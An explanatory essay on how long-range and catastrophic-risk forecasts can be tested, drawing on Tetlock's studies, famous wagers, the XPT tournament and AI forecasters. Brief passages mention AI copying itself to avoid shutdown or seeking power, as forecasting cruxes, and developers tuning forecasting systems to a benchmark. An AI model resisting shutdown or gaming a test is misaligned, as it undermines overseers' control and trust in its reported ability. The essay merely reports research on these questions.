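Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, but some forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s can. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked people what would happen over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could check the last of their 25-year answers. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts on two subjects that change slowly: which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and which national borders would move. They wanted to avoid questions that were impossible to answer, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and questions with obvious answers, such as whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb.

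### Forecasts over 25 years

The nuclear questions covered 21 candidates in each year. Tetlock asked the border questions only in 1997, and they covered 40 possible changes. Nine happened, including a secession in Sudan and a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine. He counted people as experts if they had made a career of the subject or published on it. The others were well-educated generalists.

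| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always answering "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always answering "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

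Over all three periods, the nuclear experts had an average error of 0.034, against 0.057 for the generalists. On borders, the experts did slightly worse than the generalists, 0.097 against 0.092, but the difference could easily be chance. Both groups' errors grew as they forecast further ahead, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Even at 25 years, both groups beat a forecaster who knew in advance what share of the events would happen and gave each event that probability.

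The nuclear experts did better than the generalists because they more clearly distinguished the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers from those that didn't, not because they predicted danger everywhere. Over 25 years, the experts gave the first group an average probability of 72% and the second 9%, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When generalists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the experts.

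One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that someone could reproduce most of the experts' forecasts by asking a few good questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it fears for its survival. They suggest that political scientists know less about why borders change than engineers know about what it takes to build a bomb.

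The study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, of whom four and 11 were nuclear experts. The experts' advantage depends on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered on an 11-point scale from 0 to 1, so someone who thought the chance was 4% had to choose between 0 and 10%. Tetlock told them to round such chances down, and 65% of answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but it discards what people believed about unlikely events, which matter most for forecasts of catastrophe. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that they asked fairly easy questions in a fairly calm period.

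They extrapolated the growth in error beyond 25 years. On their curves, the nuclear experts' forecasts for a century ahead would still beat those of someone who answers 50% to every question, while the border forecasters would lose that advantage after a little over 50 years. This is a low bar, because someone who knew only the base rate would also beat the 50% forecaster, unless about half the events had happened by then.

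Tetlock also asked in 1997 how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question closer to the dispute about humanity's future. For the next ten years, the nuclear experts said 5% on average and the generalists 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If somebody had, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73 (lower is better), and people would now cite the same forecasts as proof of the experts' complacency. Because history happens only once, we can't tell whether the experts judged the risk well or were lucky. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so their track records don't help anyone choose between them.

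### Why older predictions are hard to grade

Most long-range predictions come from people who did not expect anyone to check them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed such predictions for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

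Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Hardly anyone compared the forecasts with a simple method such as extending the trend, so forecasters can look skilled just because their predictions were easy. Even the best-known exercises had no apparent plan to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. If one method did beat another, researchers could rarely tell why from the studies. Finally, Muehlhauser argues that a foundation's forecasts about its own work may be too different from these past forecasts for the same record to apply.

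Grading forecasts only as right or wrong also hides how close they came. In 1980, *The Global 2000 Report to the President* projected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the projection was wrong, but only by about 4%.

The most famous list of this kind appeared in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the predictions. Muehlhauser (2017) reports that the panel judged about 45% of them accurate. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives.

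Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They may have meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive, and Muehlhauser finds support for that reading a few pages later, where they list 25 "less likely" innovations. They describe the odds of these as even, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that. If they had given each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they could have got by answering 50% every time.

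*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* takes a more favorable view of the same result. Karnofsky thinks that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. Predictions can still be useful when they are overconfident.

To help decide whether to take predictions about AI seriously, Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, asked the research group Arb to collect the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their science fiction, not for the accuracy of their predictions. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and that the scorers could settle, Clarke got 47% right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. On those Arb rated difficult, they got 58%, 48% and 6% right, respectively. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would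 have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground.

Karnofsky calls these results "fine", but he admits there is no clear standard for judging them. The scorers already knew the outcomes when they decided which predictions had been difficult. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb usually filled one in from the average of the same author's dated predictions.

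Luu, a software engineer, reached almost the opposite conclusion. He graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those he could score got more than 10% of their predictions right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu found that they tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and that they did not study their own mistakes. The people who did well were mostly insiders in their field, such as the Microsoft executives who wrote about the internet in the 1990s. But Luu chose these people from memory, after seeing that they had been right.

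He also informally checked pessimists' predictions and found them no more accurate than the optimists'. When the famines Paul Ehrlich had predicted for the 1970s did not come, Ehrlich changed the opening of his book to say "1970s and 1980s".

Luu and Karnofsky assessed different forecasters and also graded them differently. Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 show how much the grading matters. Volunteers rated 105 of them on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky counted "weakly true" as a success and still found almost three times as many failures as successes. Luu objected that anything short of "true" is false as written. In a reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a LessWrong contributor counted the ratings again and found between three and 14 true predictions, depending on how one combines the volunteers' answers. Even when only "true" counts as a success, accuracy can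 therefore be a poor 3% or a still poor 13%.

### The first results from the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids several of these problems because its participants gave probabilities in 2022 and knew their forecasts would be scored. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

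Both groups of participants badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

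Experts and superforecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. A general leaning towards optimism or pessimism cannot explain both errors, because the same people were too cautious about one technology and too hopeful about another.

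Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked in the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly.

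The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests it also beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat one that extended the trend. Tetlock and colleagues had also found that averaging forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

The institute had hoped to learn whose views about extinction to trust, but it found no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of extinction or other catastrophes. Superforecasters as a group underestimated AI and gave low estimates of its risk. Among individuals, however, accurate forecasters were no more worried than inaccurate ones, so underestimating AI may not explain the low risk estimates. These results make the superforecasters' reputation a weaker reason to accept their figure of 1% for extinction by 2100, but they do not make the experts' 6% more credible.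 Thirty-eight questions covering three years may also be too few to reveal a link that exists.

### Forecasts of AI since 2025

More recent forecasts of AI have also mostly been too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

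Forecasts for 2025 turned out better. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasters were further off on a test of simple computer tasks, where they expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, their forecast was 20 points too low. They did worse at predicting income. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that forecasters in a survey about 2025 expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what those companies actually earned.

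All these errors concern one technology in one period of rapid growth, so they are far from independent. Someone who always predicts faster progress would have done well on nearly every question since 2022 and would do badly if progress stalled. These underestimates of AI progress also don't favour either optimism or pessimism about the long run. Experts on the LEAP panel expected both longer lives and more danger if AI advanced quickly, so a forecaster who raises their estimate of AI progress should usually raise their estimates of both.

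### Simon and Ehrlich on metal prices

People who bet on a forecast have to state their terms, and they can lose money for careless claims. But they also choose which bets to accept, so a perfect record can reflect how someone picks bets more than how well they forecast. By his own count, the economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 bets, which Luu attributes to his habit of taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left one month after the deadline.

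The best-known wager about humanity's prospects began in 1980, when Julian Simon challenged anyone to name a raw material that would become more expensive. Paul Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose $1,000 worth of metal at 1980 prices, split equally among copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

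The result fits Simon's theory that people find new deposits and substitutes when a material runs short. It also depended partly on the starting date. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms. A deep recession followed, and an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, recalculated the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of them.

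Pooley and Tupy (2020), admirers of Simon, replied in *Luck or Insight?* that the metals' prices should be measured by how long people have to work to buy them. They calculated that Simon would have won roughly 70% of the ten-year periods on that measure. Both results can be right, because a price can rise faster than inflation and still rise more slowly than wages. The comparison with wages is better for judging whether people are getting richer. But Ehrlich had bet on scarcity, and a metal can become scarcer even while wages rise fast enough to make it more affordable.

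Prices don't measure changes in things that aren't traded, such as the climate. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Temperature, carbon dioxide and life expectancy all rose over the next decade, so each man was probably right about the trends he preferred.

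### Kelly and Sale on collapse by 2020

In 1995 Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of Wired, interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, who had written a sympathetic history of the Luddites and expected industrial civilisation to collapse within a few decades. Kelly challenged him to bet $1,000 on it. According to Elon University's database of predictions, Kelly bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to suffering three disasters at once: worthless currencies around the world, serious fighting between rich and poor, and large-scale damage to the environment. Bill Patrick, who edited both men's books, held the cheques.

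In CounterPunch's *2020*, Sale recalls that he had never thought about when the collapse would come and "blurted out" 2020 because it sounded familiar from eye tests and seemed far away. He also reasoned that he could hardly lose, since nobody would be collecting bets in 2020 if he was right, and the dollar would not be worth much by then even if he was wrong. Because winning a bet on collapse is worthless, a person could be sure that disaster was coming and still have no financial reason to bet on it.

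In late 2019 Sale listed the evidence on his side, including record temperatures, wars in 65 countries and $247 trillion of debt, but accepted that the collapse had not yet come. Patrick gave his verdict on 31 December 2020, and Kelly (2021) published it in full in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. Patrick scored the bet in rounds, like a boxing match, and gave the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and the worst hurricane season on record. Kelly easily won the economic round because the main currencies were sound and the American stock market had recently hit a record. Patrick called the round on war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale, because of wars in the Islamic world and unrest in the United States and Europe.

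Sale was arguably ahead on points, but Patrick read "convergence" to mean that all three disasters had to happen. One plainly had not, so he declared Kelly the winner in "a squeaker". Steven Levy, who covered the verdict for Wired, reported that Sale refused to accept it and argued that the world was much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's. The wording of the bet gave Sale some support, because Kelly had bet that the world would not even be close to the disasters, and Patrick found that it was close to at least one. Kelly now calls "close" a poor choice of word for a bet because it is completely arbitrary.

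The bet tested Sale's prediction of a rapid, worldwide collapse with three specific features, and he was wrong. He had predicted that by 2020 the dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, and Australia and much of Africa unliveable. The bet could not test his underlying doubts about endless growth, which concern a longer period. In Ecosophia's *Not the Monthly Post*, a writer who shares those doubts argues that Sale's mistake was to believe that the crash had to come soon. The same defence could be made in any year, which makes the theory harder to test.

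Kelly's confidence depends on people's growing ability to solve problems, which he thinks Sale underestimated. His main example was how quickly people responded to Covid-19. He offered to bet Sale $2,000 on the next 25 years, but Sale did not accept. Kelly expects poverty and war between nations to be rare by 2045, but extreme poverty has stopped falling, and the number of international conflicts doubled to eight in 2025.

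### Rees and Pinker on a biological disaster

Martin Rees predicted in 2002 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Steven Pinker bet against him for $400 in 2017 on Long Bets, a website where the stakes go to charity. Kelly's *A Brief History of Betting on the Future* introduced the site to Wired's readers in 2002.

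Covid-19 killed more than 1.8 million people by the end of 2020, according to official counts. Rees was right, and Pinker wrong, if the virus escaped from a laboratory rather than spreading naturally from animals. Almost six years after the deadline, nobody knows for certain which happened. In 2025 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak. The CIA leaned towards a leak in the same year, with low confidence.

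Rees and Pinker defined the number of casualties and the date clearly enough, but their bet also depended on the cause, which investigators might never be able to prove. The terms also left out how well the world copes with a pandemic, which both men care about. A natural pandemic counts in Pinker's favour even though it shows how badly the world might cope with an engineered one.

Even a clear result would have settled little. Suppose that someone who shared Rees's general view in 2017 would have put the chance of such a disaster by 2020 at 50%, and someone who shared Pinker's at 10%. An observer who thought the two views equally likely, and then learned no such disaster had happened, should raise the probability of Pinker's view from 50% to 64%. If a disaster had happened, the observer should instead raise the probability of Rees's view to 83%.

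## How beliefs about the far future can be tested

The obvious way to test a forecast for 2100 is to wait, but quiet years are weak evidence about a small risk. Take the XPT's median forecasts of a global catastrophe between 2022 and 2100, 9% from superforecasters and 20% from experts. If the risk is constant, these amount to about 0.12% and 0.29% a year. The chance of 25 years without a catastrophe is then 0.91^(25/78), or 97.0%, if the lower forecast is right, and 0.80^(25/78), or 93.1%, if the higher one is. Someone who started with equal confidence in both should, after 25 quiet years, give the lower forecast a probability of

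0.970 / (0.970 + 0.931) = 51%

If no catastrophe happened before 2100, the probability of the lower forecast would still be only 53%, and it would take about 1,800 years without one to reach 95%. A catastrophe in the first 25 years, which would kill more than 800 million people, would be much stronger evidence. It would raise the probability of the higher forecast from 50% to 70%.

Even a 5% yearly risk of nuclear war would leave a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that arrives sooner.

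### Nearer events on which the two sides disagree

One approach is to find an event in the next few years that would change people's minds about the distant future. The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk tried this, but one of its best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two sides would mostly be swayed by different evidence. The worried participants cared most about whether researchers could make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies or AI that actually sought power. AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, a popular topic, was not a strong test for either side.

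Whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown mattered to both the sceptics and the worried group. The sceptics would worry if it could. The worried group would be reassured if it still could not by 2030, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

The same event can also push an optimist and a pessimist in opposite directions. As a made-up example, suppose AI causes a disaster that kills at least 10,000 people by 2035. An optimist who had expected AI to be safe would become less hopeful. A pessimist who had expected governments to ignore the danger until something went wrong might become more hopeful, because a disaster that frightened governments into acting could make a far larger one less likely.

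| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the smaller disaster by 2035 | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, as estimated now | 2% | 20% |
| The same estimate if the smaller disaster happens | 5% | 15% |
| The same estimate if it does not happen | 1% | 25% |

Each person's present estimate must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is. For the pessimist, 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 25% = 20%, and for the optimist, 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Anyone whose figures break this rule already expects to change their mind in a particular direction, and should adjust their present estimate now.

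In this example, a disaster would narrow the gap between them from 18 percentage points to 10, while a quiet decade would widen it to 24. Both would be reasoning correctly. They disagree about how governments respond to disasters, so a better question would also cover the response.

### Trees of conditional questions

A conditional tree links such questions. Forecasters might estimate how likely one event is by 2030, how likely a second is by 2050 if the first has happened, and how likely extinction is by 2100 if both have. This can expose disagreements that a single number hides. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, one forecaster in 1997 gives North Korea a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb within ten years. Another forecaster swaps the two figures, so both put the chance that North Korea survives and gets the bomb at 18%.

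In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much they would change their minds if it did or did not happen.

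The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", which is how much a forecaster should expect to learn from its answer. A question scores well if the answer could change the forecast a lot and the forecaster thinks that answer is reasonably likely, so a question about an event that almost certainly won't happen scores badly even if the event would transform the forecaster's view.

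Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. Another informative question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year.

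The popular questions were easy to beat, because nobody had written them to shed light on extinction. The eight superforecasters also answered very quickly, and McCaslin and colleagues cannot yet check whether people will change their minds as much as they said they would. The process took a great deal of work, and even the best question provided only a small part of what a forecaster would want to know.

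Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for claims about cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of forecasting Covid-19 deaths with and without a government mask requirement. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with the requirement, because governments are more likely to impose one when an outbreak is severe. A question meant to measure the policy's effect has to specify that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same.

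### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, judges a forecast against other people's forecasts because the outcome is not yet known. In the version that Karger and colleagues recommend, organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to score well is to do the same.

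People can also win by agreeing on a bad answer. Suppose three people have to estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could each do serious research and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said 100 million after a quick search, or if they all said zero. Karger and colleagues show that this problem disappears if all the participants know that at least one of them will do serious research, and if they expect such research to lead everyone to the same answer.

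Forecasters also have a reason to ignore important evidence that the other group probably hasn't seen. Large teams reduce this problem because at least one member is likely to find the evidence. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Organisers can keep the teams anonymous to prevent friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers.

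In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things, such as oil prices and Covid cases, for the end of that month. Some could win a prize for being accurate, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and some by luck. People who tried to match the panel were as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than those whose prizes depended on luck. On a second measure, which also scored the ranges people gave, those who tried to match the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy.

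This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but the task was much easier than forecasting extinction because the answers arrived within weeks and the superforecasters on the panel had current data. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the experiment did not really test reciprocal scoring, since participants were predicting a separate panel and not one another.

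In the XPT, forecasters who were good at predicting other people's answers gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than those who were bad at it. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best put the risk from all causes at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate would tend to predict the group badly even if the estimate was right.

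### Agreeing in advance what would count

Tetlock and colleagues argue that debates about long-range forecasting never end because each side can explain away any result. Their nuclear experts did well over 25 years, but people who think such forecasts are hopeless could call that luck. People who think forecasting can improve could say that the border experts did no better than generalists because they had been rushed.

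One proposal is for rival schools to design a study together. Each side first explains the other's position to the other's satisfaction. Before seeing the results, both sides then limit the excuses they will accept and state how likely they think each result is. For example, the sceptics might give a 10% chance that the study will find that expertise clearly improves forecasts more than 25 years ahead, while their opponents give it 50%. If the study does find this, an observer should multiply the odds in the opponents' favour by five.

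Each side would nominate some questions that it expects the other to get wrong, so that neither can choose only convenient ones. Outside reviewers would then grade both sides on how readily they dismiss awkward findings and whether they make new, testable predictions. Tetlock and colleagues call this a "Lakatosian scorecard", after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

This would improve on a wager like Kelly and Sale's, which settled who should pay but not how far either man should change his mind. But Tetlock and colleagues concede that one reviewer may see dogmatism where another sees a reasonable defence, and people who don't care about their reputation with the reviewers can break a promise to change their minds.

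*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a plan to apply the same idea to existential risk. Rivals would agree beforehand which nearer events would change their estimates. They would still have to find such events, which was difficult in the collaboration on AI risk.

### How wording changes a tiny probability

All these methods depend on people being able to express small probabilities as numbers, and the XPT's survey of the public showed that this is hard. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when respondents answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

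A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a test of whether the format or the examples shown with each version caused this gap. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of tiny percentages, such as the 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing examples of ordinary odds, such as the 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails. If the first group's estimates were still far higher, the format would be responsible.

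Asking people about a very unlikely event may also distort their answers. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat such an event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it.

The logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend for rare catastrophes, would give forecasters more reason to take care than the Brier score does. Higher scores are worse under both rules. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance scores 0.980 if it happens, and one who gives it a 0.01% chance scores only slightly worse, at 0.9998. The logarithmic score is −ln(f) when the event happens, where f is the forecast probability, so the same two forecasters would score 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of zero would score infinity. This cannot help with extinction itself, because nobody would be alive to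 calculate the scores.

Experts' answers can be misread if the question is unusual. The LEAP survey asked its experts what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that this is not a probability. Someone who expects a party to win 23% of the vote is not giving it a 23% chance of winning the election. The world could also resemble the rapid scenario more than the others without fully matching it. The institute corrected its wording to present the 23% as a prediction of the panel's vote.

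Definitions that sound alike can produce very different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, changing how a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

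### Whether AI can forecast better than people

Asking AI models is much quicker than running a tournament, and they now forecast short-range events well. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks them questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates about things like share prices. The other half are "market" questions from websites where people forecast or bet on events.

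The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first to do so. The differences were small enough that they could be due to chance, so the institute considers the result stronger evidence that AI has matched superforecasters than that it has surpassed them.

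Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even that. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared the latest AI systems with forecasts people made in July 2024. Those people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The institute acknowledges that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts grow less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also considers some of the market questions trivial, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection about the old forecasts is sound.

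Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market, because one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entries, all of which could see a recent market price or crowd forecast for every market question. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than if they had repeated that price or forecast. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of entries, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

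This matters for forecasts of extinction because there is no useful market price to copy, since nobody would be left to collect the winnings. AIRO's median forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 are within about a percentage point of those of the XPT's experts. AIRO may have reached its forecasts independently, or it may be repeating what people have already written.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a good score on a test may not mean good forecasting elsewhere, because developers can tune a system to the test and the test's questions may be unrepresentative. ForecastBench avoids another problem the paper describes, in which a model tested on past events already has information about how they turned out.

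Skill on short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts about 2100 for people either. The tournaments that identified the original superforecasters used questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, accept that the benefits of their methods probably fall towards zero as events get rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly. In the XPT's early results, short-range accuracy had no link with beliefs about extinction, so they give no reason to assume that the skill transfers.

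### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Some critics think no improvement in method can help. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and long records, and aviation experts have a century of crashes, but nobody has data on extinction caused by AI. In her view, averaging many experts' guesses just combines many baseless numbers into one. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

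Nassim Taleb and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from statistics in 2022, arguing that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can predict rare and enormous events. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise the objection, predicting next year's temperature 10% more accurately does not matter if superforecasters miss a 1-in-10,000 chance of a sudden 3°C jump. Taleb would rather protect society against disasters that could spread everywhere than try to estimate how likely they are.

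Tetlock and colleagues reply that precaution needs probabilities too. People have told frightening stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A society that acted on every such story would have to give up almost every new technology, so it has to ignore some of them, which means judging them too unlikely to act on. They also ask what an American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

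Better forecasters also raise fewer false alarms. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both detect half of all real threats, but superforecasters raise the alarm in 16% of harmless cases and ordinary forecasters in 31%. The illustration uses approximate results from forecasting tournaments, so it supports their case for ordinary events more than for extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that better forecasts would save an enormous number of lives in expectation, even if forecasts improved only for events one to five years ahead.

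Sarma and colleagues suggest relying less on exact probabilities. A planner who hears that an event has a 20% chance does not learn whether any policy would change that chance. They advise governments to prepare for several plausible futures and to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. This is sensible, but a planner still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to prepare for.

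The critics are right that nobody can tell whether 9% or 20% is closer to the truth, but for many decisions the difference hardly matters. If a programme cut the risk of a global catastrophe that would kill 800 million people by a tenth, it would save 7.2 million lives in expectation at a risk of 9%, 16 million at 20%, and about five at 1 in 15 million. Either of the first two figures would justify spending a great deal.
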